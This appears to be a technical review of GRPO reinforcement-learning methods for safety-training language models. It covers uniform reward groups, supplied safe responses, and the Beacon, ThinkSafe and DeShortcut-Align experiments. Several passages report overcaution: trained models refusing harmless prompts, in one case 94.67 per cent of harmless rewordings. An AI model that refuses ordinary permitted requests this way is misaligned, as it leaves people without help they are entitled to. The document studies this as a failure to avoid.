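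The update more than doubled the refusal's probability, which raised the chance that a group of eight contains a refusal from 8 to 17 per cent. GRPO can learn from such a group in the usual way. That is the benefit in Nie and colleagues' theorem, but it depends on the refusal's starting probability. If that were one in 10,000, the same step would raise it only to about one in 5,000, and more than 99.8 per cent of groups would still contain no refusal.

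A group of eight blunt letters is also a lopsided sample. With six blunt letters and two veiled ones, the same rule raises the blunt letter's score, because blunt letters made up only 75 per cent of the group but 90 per cent of the model's responses. Averaged over all-unsafe groups, these pushes mostly cancel, leaving an update that favours the refusal but is only about a ninth as long as the one in the table. The rest of each group's update shifts the model between kinds of violation, and these shifts don't average out in a run that visits the prompt only a few times.

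Negative training works much better when the safe response is already the main alternative. If the model wrote a blunt letter 60 per cent of the time, a veiled one 5 per cent and a refusal 35 per cent, about 95 per cent of the probability that a small step took from blunt letters would go to refusals. But only 3 per cent of groups of eight would be all unsafe. All-unsafe groups are common on prompts where safe responses are rare, and a penalty helps least on those prompts.

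Real models share parameters between responses, so the four-way example is too pessimistic in one respect. Penalizing blunt threats also weakens whatever they have in common with veiled ones, such as an opening that agrees to write the letter. But sharing can also hurt, since a refusal that begins with the same sympathetic sentence as a letter could lose probability when the letter is penalized. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found that gradients from wrong answers sometimes shrank or reversed the gain in probability of correct ones, though on other samples they helped.

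A long series of penalties can push a model towards broken text. In mathematics training, broken text is wrong and receives another penalty, but a safety classifier may well label it safe. Training would then reinforce it, unless a second reward measures whether the response is useful.

### What a fixed reference does to all-safe groups

With the advantage 2r − 1, eight safe responses get +1 each. By the same argument as in the theorem, all-safe groups contribute p^(G−1)∇p to the expected update, so on average they too make safe responses more likely, which they don't do under plain GRPO.

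The problem is which safe responses they reinforce. Suppose the model now never writes the letter, and gives a flat refusal 70 per cent of the time and a reply with useful alternatives 30 per cent of the time. If every response gets +1, a group of eight with six flat refusals raises the score of flat refusals, because six in eight is more than 70 per cent, and a group with five lowers it. Neither kind of reply has an advantage on average, but nothing restores the balance, so it drifts at random. If flat refusals reach almost 100 per cent, they tend to stay there because the alternatives no longer appear in the samples. This is the more likely end point because flat refusals start ahead.

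A binary safety reward also gives a 1 for refusing a harmless request, such as one for a cake recipe. If the model refuses such requests, a fixed reference reinforces the refusals at full strength every time those prompts come up, and the habit can spread to other prompts. Standard GRPO at least makes no update when every response in a group is a refusal, because the rewards are all equal.

Zhu and colleagues measured the narrowing effect in mathematics by training only on correct answers. Single-attempt accuracy on MATH rose from 63.2 to 74.1 per cent, but the share of problems the model solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 96.9 to 91.2 per cent. Training only on wrong answers kept that share at 96.9 per cent.

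Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Save Your Saturated Data*, tested the all-correct case directly. They trained two Qwen3 models only on problems that the untrained model had solved eight times out of eight. One of their methods adds k imaginary rewards of 0 to each all-correct group, which gives every real response an advantage of

$$\hat{A} = \sqrt{k/G}$$

or 0.61 for k = 3 and G = 8. (Their version uses the sample formula for σ and comes out slightly lower.) On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, three added zeros raised the average over eight benchmarks from 28.9 with GRPO to 30.7. On the 4-billion model, every number of added zeros did worse than GRPO's 38.7, and three of the five variants fell below the untrained model's 35.8. They conclude that a larger advantage carries no information about which correct answer is better.

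A developer can avoid the problem by changing the constant reference to 1, so that a violation gets −1 and a safe response gets 0. All-safe groups then produce no update, and the average update over all groups still points along ∇p. This is the same as Zhu and colleagues' training on wrong answers only. NGRPO's imaginary maximum also gives all-safe groups no update when rewards are binary.

### Supplying a safe response

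The remaining methods give the optimizer an actual safe response. This supplies the missing average s̄ over safe responses, which provides a direction that the model's own samples lack.

The most direct method is to replace one of the eight letters with a refusal written in advance, by hand or by a stronger model. Nan and colleagues describe LUFFY, a method from mathematics that replaces one response per group this way. The group is now mixed, so the update moves probability from letters to refusals.

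In the four-way example, with seven blunt letters and the same step size as before, the probability of refusal rises from 1 to 69 per cent. Much of this rise comes from the update being almost four times as long. If both updates have the same length, the probability reaches 4.7 per cent with a supplied response and 2.2 per cent with the penalty alone. Veiled threats still become more likely in both cases, because the group contained none to penalize.

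The drawback is that the update no longer estimates ∇p for the current model, because a response the model would almost never write now makes up one of the eight draws. The update also pushes hardest on that response's unlikely wording. If the trainer uses the same text each time the prompt comes up, the model may learn that text instead of learning to judge threatening letters.

Adding a hint to the prompt keeps the wording of the responses closer to the model's own. The trainer adds an instruction, for example to decline if the letter would frighten its recipient, and samples one or two of the eight responses with it. It then removes the hint and computes the gradient as if those responses had answered the plain prompt. If the hint stayed in, the model would learn to refuse only when reminded. If the model ignores the hint, every response in the group is still unsafe. Scaf-GRPO, which He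 and colleagues cite, adds help to the prompt for hard mathematics problems.

Yang and colleagues, whose added zeros hurt the larger model, also tried the opposite of a hint. For problems that the model always solved, they instructed it to write two deliberately wrong solutions per group of eight. This was their best method, raising the average from 28.9 to 31.5 on the smaller model and from 38.7 to 41.2 on the larger. But when they instead kept a correct solution and replaced only its final answer with a wrong one, the averages fell below GRPO's, to 27.7 and 33.4.

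That result is a reason to be careful with supplied refusals. A stock refusal pasted onto reasoning that already planned the letter has the same mismatch between the body of the response and its reward. The model should learn more from a response whose reasoning leads to the refusal. If Yang and colleagues' method were used on all-safe groups, the model would write threatening letters so that it can be trained against them. This could produce rare violations that ordinary sampling misses, but only the kinds that the instruction elicits.

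The third way is a supervised loss, which leaves the group alone and adds a term of its own:

$$L_{\text{sup}} = -\lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{safe}} \mid x)$$

Here y_safe is a safe response written in advance and λ sets the weight. The term has the same gradient as a policy update on y_safe with the advantage fixed at λ. It needs no comparison between samples, so it works when all eight are letters. In the four-way example it lowers the scores of veiled threats and poems as well as blunt threats, because directly raising the probability of one response takes probability from all the others. RELIFT, another method that Nan and colleagues describe, alternates reinforcement learning with supervised training.

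If the trainer applies the supervised loss every time a prompt comes up, it keeps pushing the model towards the reference text even after the model has learned to refuse. This carries the same risk of stock refusals as using a fixed reference on all-safe groups. Applying the loss only after an all-unsafe group limits that risk to the prompts where the model needs help.

Yang and colleagues found that supervised training on a teacher's solutions left both models slightly below their untrained averages, but they used problems that the models already solved. On a prompt where the model never refuses, a supplied refusal contains information that the model's own samples don't, so their result provides little evidence about that case.

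## What happened when these methods were used in safety training?

Chen and colleagues ran the most direct test of these remedies on harmful prompts, comparing plain GRPO with three general remedies and their own method. Their method cut unsafe behaviour far more than the others did, but it is harder to tell how much of that gain came from repairing uniform groups. Other researchers have done safety runs that help here, although few of them counted such groups.

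### A method built for safety training

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and two DeepSeek-R1-Distill models with 7 and 8 billion. The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models had learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek's larger R1 model. Each run lasted 4,500 steps, with eight responses per prompt. Training changed only LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to the attention layers. A reward model, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, gave each response continuous scores for safety, usefulness and honesty.

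Their method, called Beacon, adds four parts to GRPO:

- A filter keeps only the pairs of responses with the widest gaps in advantage, here three pairs out of four.
- For every harmful prompt, a supervised loss raises the probability of a safe response written in advance. It applies whether or not the group was all unsafe, and its weight is 1.
- Harmful prompts earn the safety score alone. Harmless prompts earn either the safety score or the average of the three scores, whichever is lower, so a safe but useless refusal scores poorly. A response in the wrong format earns 0.
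- An extra KL penalty holds the model near its earlier behaviour on harmless prompts only. GRPO's own KL penalty and entropy bonus still apply to all prompts.

In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) put an instruction to refuse in front of each harmful prompt, sampled the untrained model's response, and kept it if the classifier Llama-Guard-3 labelled it safe. They then trained the model on these responses with ordinary supervised learning, without reinforcement learning.

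For testing, Chen and colleagues sampled one response to each prompt in three harmful sets (HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak) and used Llama-Guard-3 to count the harmful ones. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, they counted refusals. Their "safety error" is the average of the four percentages:

| Model | Untrained | Plain GRPO | Supervised training only | Beacon |
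|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 22.58 | 24.94 | 5.05 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.57 | 15.52 | 4.50 | 1.88 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 43.73 | 24.69 | 29.46 | 16.26 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 39.10 | 16.12 | 19.09 | 6.27 |

Beacon had the lowest error on all four models and the highest average on four reasoning benchmarks. When GPT-6 and human annotators replaced Llama-Guard-3 as judges of the Qwen3-8B responses, Beacon's error was nearly the same, at 2.10 and 1.94 respectively. Four automated jailbreak methods succeeded against Beacon 1.33 per cent of the time on average, compared with 11.75 per cent for plain GRPO.

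Plain GRPO gave mixed results. On Qwen3-4B, the rate of harmful responses to StrongREJECT's 313 prompts rose from 8.31 to 31.95 per cent, while the rates on the other two sets fell. All-unsafe groups are an unlikely cause, because the untrained model already handled 92 per cent of the StrongREJECT prompts safely. The entropy bonus could have made rare harmful responses more likely by flattening the output distribution, but the same settings halved the rate of harmful responses to StrongREJECT on Qwen3-8B. Each model had only one run, so the increase could also be due to chance.

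On the 8-billion-parameter distilled model, plain GRPO cut harmful responses by more than half on all three sets of harmful prompts, but refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose from 0.4 to 25.6 per cent. With Beacon, refusals stayed at 0.4 per cent. Plain GRPO did slightly better on HarmBench, with 18.77 per cent harmful responses against Beacon's 20.93, so Beacon's lower average came from the other three sets.

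### Three general remedies gave no gain

Chen and colleagues also tried three remedies on Qwen3-8B. NGRPO adds an imaginary top reward to each group, and GDPO standardizes each reward separately. The third, MDP-GRPO (Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues, *MDP-GRPO*, 2026), was designed for instructions with several checkable constraints, such as a required ending or a forbidden word.

MDP-GRPO combines several changes. The most relevant one mixes the standardized advantage with a second advantage that does not depend on the group. For an instruction with C constraints, of which a response satisfies a fraction r, the second advantage is

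$$\delta_i = 2\sqrt{C}\,(r_i - 0.5)$$

The constant 0.5 is the score random guessing would get if each constraint had a 50% chance of being met. With a single safety rule, C is 1 and the formula becomes 2r − 1, the fixed reference that Nie and colleagues used. MDP-GRPO therefore, like their method, tends to reinforce whatever safe wording the model is already most likely to produce.

Before mixing the two advantages, MDP-GRPO passes each through a function that levels off for large values and weights negative ones more heavily. This caps the size of each update and makes violations count for more than successes. Optionally, it also applies a stronger KL penalty to responses with negative advantages.

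MDP-GRPO also samples each response in a group at a different temperature, for example 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, to make the group more varied. Whether this helps depends on the temperature used before. Suppose a model refuses once in a hundred attempts at temperature 1, and a single token determines whether it refuses. Four samples at temperature 1 include a refusal about 4 per cent of the time, but four samples at the mixed temperatures include one only about 1 per cent of the time, because lower temperatures make rare responses rarer.

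In their own experiments, Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B on 3,000 prompts with one to six constraints each. On the Llama model, the share of responses that met every constraint was up to 5 per cent higher than with GRPO.

None of the three remedies improved on plain GRPO in safety training:

| Qwen3-8B | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak | XSTest refusals | Safety error |
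|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.05 | 4.47 | 38.35 | 0.40 | 19.57 |
| GRPO | 27.74 | 2.24 | 30.10 | 2.00 | 15.52 |
| NGRPO | 27.08 | 2.56 | 32.30 | 2.40 | 16.09 |
| GDPO | 28.74 | 2.56 | 31.50 | 1.60 | 16.10 |
| MDP-GRPO | 28.57 | 3.83 | 31.35 | 2.40 | 16.54 |
| Beacon | 3.99 | 0.32 | 2.00 | 1.20 | 1.88 |

The four GRPO variants differ by about one point or less, which is too little to rank them with one run each. Chen and colleagues conclude that general methods for handling collapsed advantages are not enough for safety training.

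The result may reflect the reward more than the remedies. Nan and colleagues built NGRPO for exact ties, which ArmoRM's continuous scores rarely produce, so it had few tied groups to repair. With continuous scores, it also penalizes nearly tied refusals about as hard as nearly tied violations. MDP-GRPO's constant of 0.5 makes sense only if scores below 0.5 mean that a response is unsafe, which a reward model's scale does not guarantee. Beacon's reward uses only the safety score on harmful prompts, so if GDPO trained on the same reward, it had no second score to separate on those prompts.

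The comparison also leaves out two obvious candidates, dynamic sampling and Dr. GRPO. Dr. GRPO would have been a natural method to test with continuous scores because it keeps nearly tied scores from producing full-sized updates.

### Where did Beacon's gain come from?

Much of Beacon's reduction in safety error may come from the supervised data. On Qwen3-8B, training on the *ThinkSafe* responses alone lowered the error from 19.57 to 4.50, which is 85 per cent of Beacon's reduction. The share is 84 per cent on Qwen3-4B, but 52 and 61 per cent on the distilled models, where reinforcement learning seems to have added more. Chen and colleagues probably reused the supervised results from Lee and colleagues, since the figures match to two decimal places. Differences in set-up could therefore account for part of the gap between those results and Beacon's.

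Another run used supervised training followed by GRPO, and its error was 12.49, much worse than the 4.50 from supervised training alone. The difference would be striking if both runs used the same data, but its row gives 23.24 per cent for both HarmBench and WildJailbreak, which may be a copying error.

The ablation removes parts of Beacon on Qwen3-8B:

| Filter | Safe references | Separate rewards | KL on harmless prompts | Safety error | XSTest refusals | Safe responses to harmful prompts in training |
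|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | No | 5.16 | 10.20 | 24.34% |
| Yes | Yes | No | No | 2.36 | 14.40 | 49.74% |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5.42 | 1.40 | 50.46% |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 4.68 | 1.60 | 50.38% |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 2.04 | 7.80 | 50.32% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 2.25 | 6.60 | 50.34% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.88 | 1.20 | 50.64% |

Chen and colleagues emphasize the first two rows. Adding safe references raised the share of safe responses during training from 24.34 to 49.74 per cent and more than halved the safety error. They take this as evidence that the references make up for the feedback GRPO lacks.

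The fourth row weakens that reading, because the share of safe responses still reached 50.38 per cent with separate rewards and the extra KL penalty but no safe references. Safe references are therefore sufficient for the increase but not necessary. They still lower the final error, from 4.68 to 1.88 when added to the other three parts.

The filter's effect is the hardest result to reconcile with the collapse account. Adding only the filter to plain GRPO cut the error from 15.52 to 5.16, three quarters of the improvement achieved by the full method. Removing the filter from the full method also increased the error more than removing the safe references did (5.42 against 4.68). If all-unsafe groups were the main problem, one would expect removing the safe references to do more harm, because the filter supplies no safe response. When all eight rewards are equal, it keeps six responses whose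 advantages are zero.

The filter should also have little effect in groups with varied scores. If the eight scores are evenly spaced, it discards the two in the middle, whose standardized advantages are +0.22 and −0.22. These make up 6 per cent of the total push in the group. The KL penalty and the entropy bonus also no longer apply to the discarded responses. This could matter at coefficients of 1.0, but Chen and colleagues did not test it separately.

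The filter-only run may have differed from plain GRPO in more than the filter. The model trained with the filter refused 10.20 per cent of harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 2.00 per cent for the one trained without it, and it is hard to see why dropping middling responses would make a model refuse more. A reward that scored harmless prompts on safety alone would explain the difference better. The ablation has no plain GRPO row trained under the same conditions, so it can't show whether the filter caused the difference.

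The error of 2.36 listed in the second row also can't be the average of all four benchmarks, because XSTest refusals of 14.40 per cent alone would bring that average to at least 3.60. That figure presumably leaves XSTest out, while the 1.88 for the full method includes it, so small differences in the error column may not be reliable.

### Did the groups collapse in the main runs?

The finding that half of all groups were entirely unsafe came from a preliminary study with binary rewards. Beacon's main runs used continuous scores, which rarely tie.

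To track collapse during training, Chen and colleagues count an all-unsafe group as collapsed when every advantage in it is smaller than 0.05 in size. With standardized advantages, this condition is very hard to meet. The square root of the average squared advantage in a group is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_i \hat{A}_i^2} = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma + \varepsilon}$$

If every advantage is below 0.05, this ratio is too, so σ must be less than about a twentieth of ε. With ε at one millionth, the eight scores must agree to within roughly 0.00000005. An all-unsafe group with scores of 0.02 and 0.03 therefore does not count as collapsed, although GRPO's update for it contains almost no information about safety.

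Some groups could still meet the condition. If all eight responses fail the format check, perhaps because each ran past the length limit, they all earn exactly 0. A reward model running at low numerical precision can also round close scores to the same value. In the plots for Qwen3-8B, adding the filter, then the safe references, then the remaining parts generally lowered the collapsed share, the share of all-unsafe groups, and the variety of unsafe responses. The fall in all-unsafe groups is the most useful of these results because it doesn't depend on the advantages.

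The plots cannot show how often near-ties misdirected training. One could measure this by comparing each group's reward spread with the reward model's noise, or by counting how often a violating response had the highest advantage in its group.

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) is one of the few papers to compare binary and continuous rewards from the same judge in safety training. Its continuous GRPO reward is a judge model's probability that a response is safe. Training with this reward lowered the success rate of HarmBench attacks to 4.0 and 15.3 per cent in two runs on a Llama model, and to about a fifth of its starting value on a Qwen model. The reduction was smaller when the same probability was converted to a binary reward.

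This fits the account of uniform groups, because a probability can distinguish between eight responses that would all get the same yes-or-no verdict. But probabilities also rank the responses within mixed groups, and the comparison does not show how much each benefit contributed. It does suggest that, with this judge, the benefit of the extra information outweighed the harm from inflated near-ties.

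The probability reward made the models less helpful. All 15 saved versions of the Llama model lost to the untrained model on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness. Adding a helpfulness score on harmless and general prompts more than recovered the lost helpfulness on Llama but not on Qwen. In three of four runs with this added score, the attack success rate stayed the same or fell further.

### One model, two very different GRPO runs

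Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, also trained the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek distilled model with plain GRPO. It began at nearly the same level of safety as in the other study but ended very differently:

| | Chen and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Responses per prompt | 8 | 4 |
| Source of the reward | ArmoRM safety score | GPT-4o as judge |
| KL coefficient | 1.0 | 0.001 |
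| Entropy bonus | Coefficient of 1.0 | None listed |
| Harmful responses on WildJailbreak | 53.15% to 36.50% | 54.8% to 0% |
| Refusals on XSTest | 1.2% to 6.4% | 0% to 70% |

The benchmark samples differ, and Liu and colleagues count anything short of full help on XSTest as a refusal, but these differences are too small to explain a gap of this size. Plain GRPO can evidently teach this model to refuse nearly everything, even with only four responses per prompt, so uniform groups didn't prevent the safety reward from having a large effect.

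The KL penalty may explain the weaker result. Its coefficient of 1.0 is a thousand times the value in *DeShortcut-Align*, and the penalty pulls the model towards its behaviour before safety training on every prompt. Lee and colleagues used 0.04 when they trained Qwen3-0.6B with GRPO and a continuous safety score. The model's safety error fell from 48.22 to 37.0, and its reasoning average rose slightly. Other settings differed too, so confirming this explanation would require a run that changed only the coefficient.

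The entropy bonus is also unusual, since none of the other safety runs described here is reported to use one. Without the bonus, the flattening theorem predicts no unsafe diversification.

### Removing the prompts that give no gradient

Liu and colleagues dealt with uniform groups before training by estimating how often the model handled each prompt safely and dropping prompts with a rate of exactly 0 or 1. They call these prompts "mathematically redundant" because equal rewards give zero advantages. They kept 400 harmful prompts for the 4- and 7-billion-parameter models and 340 for a 14-billion-parameter model.

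That holds for one group, but not for a prompt over the rest of the run, because p changes as the model trains. A prompt that the model always gets wrong at the start may yield mixed groups once training on other prompts has made refusals more common. The estimate can also be wrong. If a developer tested each prompt four times, a prompt with a 10 per cent chance of a safe response would produce only unsafe ones 66 per cent of the time, and could be wrongly ruled out. Dynamic sampling avoids this mistake by keeping the prompt in the data set and trying it again.

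Dropping the hardest prompts does not seem to have limited the measured safety. Averaged over three benchmarks of harmful prompts, the 7-billion-parameter model responded safely to 46.42 per cent of prompts before training and 99.91 per cent after plain GRPO. But the study has no run without the filter, so we can't tell whether the filter helped. The model also refused 74.33 per cent of prompts on three benchmarks of harmless prompts. If it learned to refuse anything that looks dangerous, it would refuse the dropped prompts too, which would hide any harm from leaving them out.

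Liu and colleagues wrote a harmless version of each of 150 harmful prompts, keeping the same alarming words. The model trained with plain GRPO responded safely to 98.67 per cent of the harmful prompts but also refused 94.67 per cent of the harmless ones.

### What happens once every response is safe

In the training curves in *DeShortcut-Align*, the reward rose quickly over the first 40 steps, and refusals of harmless prompts rose with it. Between steps 40 and 100, the reward stayed near its maximum while refusals kept rising. After step 100, the policy-gradient loss dropped sharply. Liu and colleagues call this phase gradient starvation.

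This is the all-safe case in practice. Once the model refuses every training prompt, thoughtful and reflexive refusals earn the same reward, so the model keeps refusing the way it already does. A loss of zero is only weak evidence that the gradient is missing, though, because the advantages in a group sum to zero. With the per-response averaging in the paper's formula, the loss is zero at the first gradient step even for a mixed group. The share of groups whose responses all got the same reward would have been a better measure.

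The same base model refused 79.33 per cent of harmless prompts when trained with PPO, slightly more than with GRPO. PPO has a value model, so it does not depend on comparing responses within a group. The reward and the choice of prompts therefore seem to matter more here than the group mean.

The remedy in *DeShortcut-Align* has two main parts. The first adds harmless prompts that reuse alarming words from the harmful ones (220 prompts for the smaller models) and rewards helpful answers to them. The second hides the chat template (the fixed markers around the user's message) and trains the model to give the same safe response without it. The second part applies only to responses that the judge scores above 0.8, so the model still learns from it when all four responses are safe, but not when all four are unsafe.

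With both parts, refusals of harmless prompts fell from 74.33 to 31.00 per cent, while safe responses to harmful prompts fell only from 99.91 to 97.07 per cent. The reward stayed between about 0.85 and 0.95 instead of saturating. The harmless prompts accounted for most of the drop in refusals, since the rate was 70 per cent without them. The model got some of these prompts wrong, so rewards differed within groups.

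The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes the same trade-off. Training Qwen3-4B on the classifier's verdict alone produced near-perfect safety but an extremely high refusal rate. With a reward that also scores helpfulness and penalizes refusals, safety rose from about 60 to over 97 per cent without the surge in refusals. If every prompt had a 60 per cent chance of a safe response, 98 per cent of groups of eight responses would contain both safe and unsafe ones. At a 97 per cent chance, about 22 per cent would. Real prompts differ in how often they get a safe response, so the true shares are lower. Even so, the run started in the conditions where GRPO works best, so its success is not evidence about prompts that the model never refuses.

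*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with eight responses per prompt. Harmless prompts and ambiguous ones, which sound harmful but are not, served the same purpose there. The researchers varied the share of harmful prompts in a set of 2,000 from 10 to 90 per cent. More harmful prompts made the model safer, but it refused more often and reasoned less. Adding ambiguous prompts lowered refusals with no loss of safety.

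The safety reward also has an unusual shape that suits GRPO. A moderation system scores each answer for several kinds of harm, and any answer whose highest score is below 0.1 earns the full reward of 1. Above that threshold, the reward is 1 minus the highest score. Eight clean refusals therefore tie exactly and produce no update, whereas a fully continuous reward would have led GRPO to enlarge the trivial differences between them. Eight harmful answers still get slightly different rewards, so the problem remains when every answer is harmful.

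### Starting from a model that sometimes refuses

A supervised warm-up also makes mixed groups more common, since it gives the model some safe behaviour for the reward to reinforce. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* suggests that the warm-up should be light. Its warm-up used about 3,600 responses that DeepSeek-R1 had written to 1,000 harmful prompts, with three passes at a low learning rate. A heavier version, with six passes at about three times the learning rate, led to a worse balance between safety and refusals after GRPO.

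They attribute the difference to the lightly trained model's more diverse responses, which gave GRPO more to compare. But they trace the benefit mainly to exploration on harmless prompts, where the model discovered more helpful answers, and they did not count mixed groups. The result therefore supports keeping responses varied, though it does not show that variety fixed all-unsafe groups.

Lee and colleagues show how much a prompt's wording affects the chance of a safe response. Before their safety training, Qwen3-8B gave harmful responses to 35 per cent of HarmBench prompts and 38 per cent of WildJailbreak prompts. When they added an instruction to refuse, Llama-Guard-3 rejected only 0.16 per cent of Qwen3-8B's responses to harmful training prompts, compared with 4.84 per cent for a 0.6-billion-parameter model and 12.86 per cent for a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model. Because these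 models usually respond safely when told to refuse, sampling one response in each group with the instruction would turn most all-unsafe groups into mixed ones. Lee and colleagues caution that this may fail for a model that has never had safety training.

They also sampled five responses to each prompt without the instruction and kept the prompt only if all five were safe. After training on this data, Qwen3-8B had a safety error of 21.3, slightly worse than the untrained model's 19.6 and far worse than the 4.5 achieved with the instruction. If the model answers a prompt safely with probability p, the prompt is kept with probability p⁵, so a prompt answered safely half the time is kept only 3 per cent of the time. The remaining data come almost entirely from prompts that the model already handles well, which are the same prompts that give all-safe groups under GRPO.

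In a final comparison in *ThinkSafe*, Lee and colleagues tested GRPO against self-distillation on Qwen3-0.6B. In self-distillation, the model responds to the plain prompt, and a frozen copy that has seen the instruction to refuse supplies a target for every token. Both methods train on responses from the current model, so the comparison separates the effect of the reward from that of the sampling. Self-distillation does not need the responses to differ, so a group of eight violations is as useful as any other.

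| Qwen3-0.6B | Safety error | Reasoning average | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 48.22 | 44.95 | |
| GRPO | 37.0 | 45.7 | 21.3 |
| Self-distillation | 28.9 | 45.7 | 37.2 |
| Supervised training on instructed responses | 29.65 | 43.97 | 3.05 |

Self-distillation cut the safety error by 8 points more than GRPO did, with the same reasoning score. We would expect this if GRPO had no direction to update in on prompts where the model rarely refuses. Some of the 8 points may also come from the instruction, which gives the frozen copy information about which prompts are harmful. In GRPO, that information comes only from the reward, after the model has responded.
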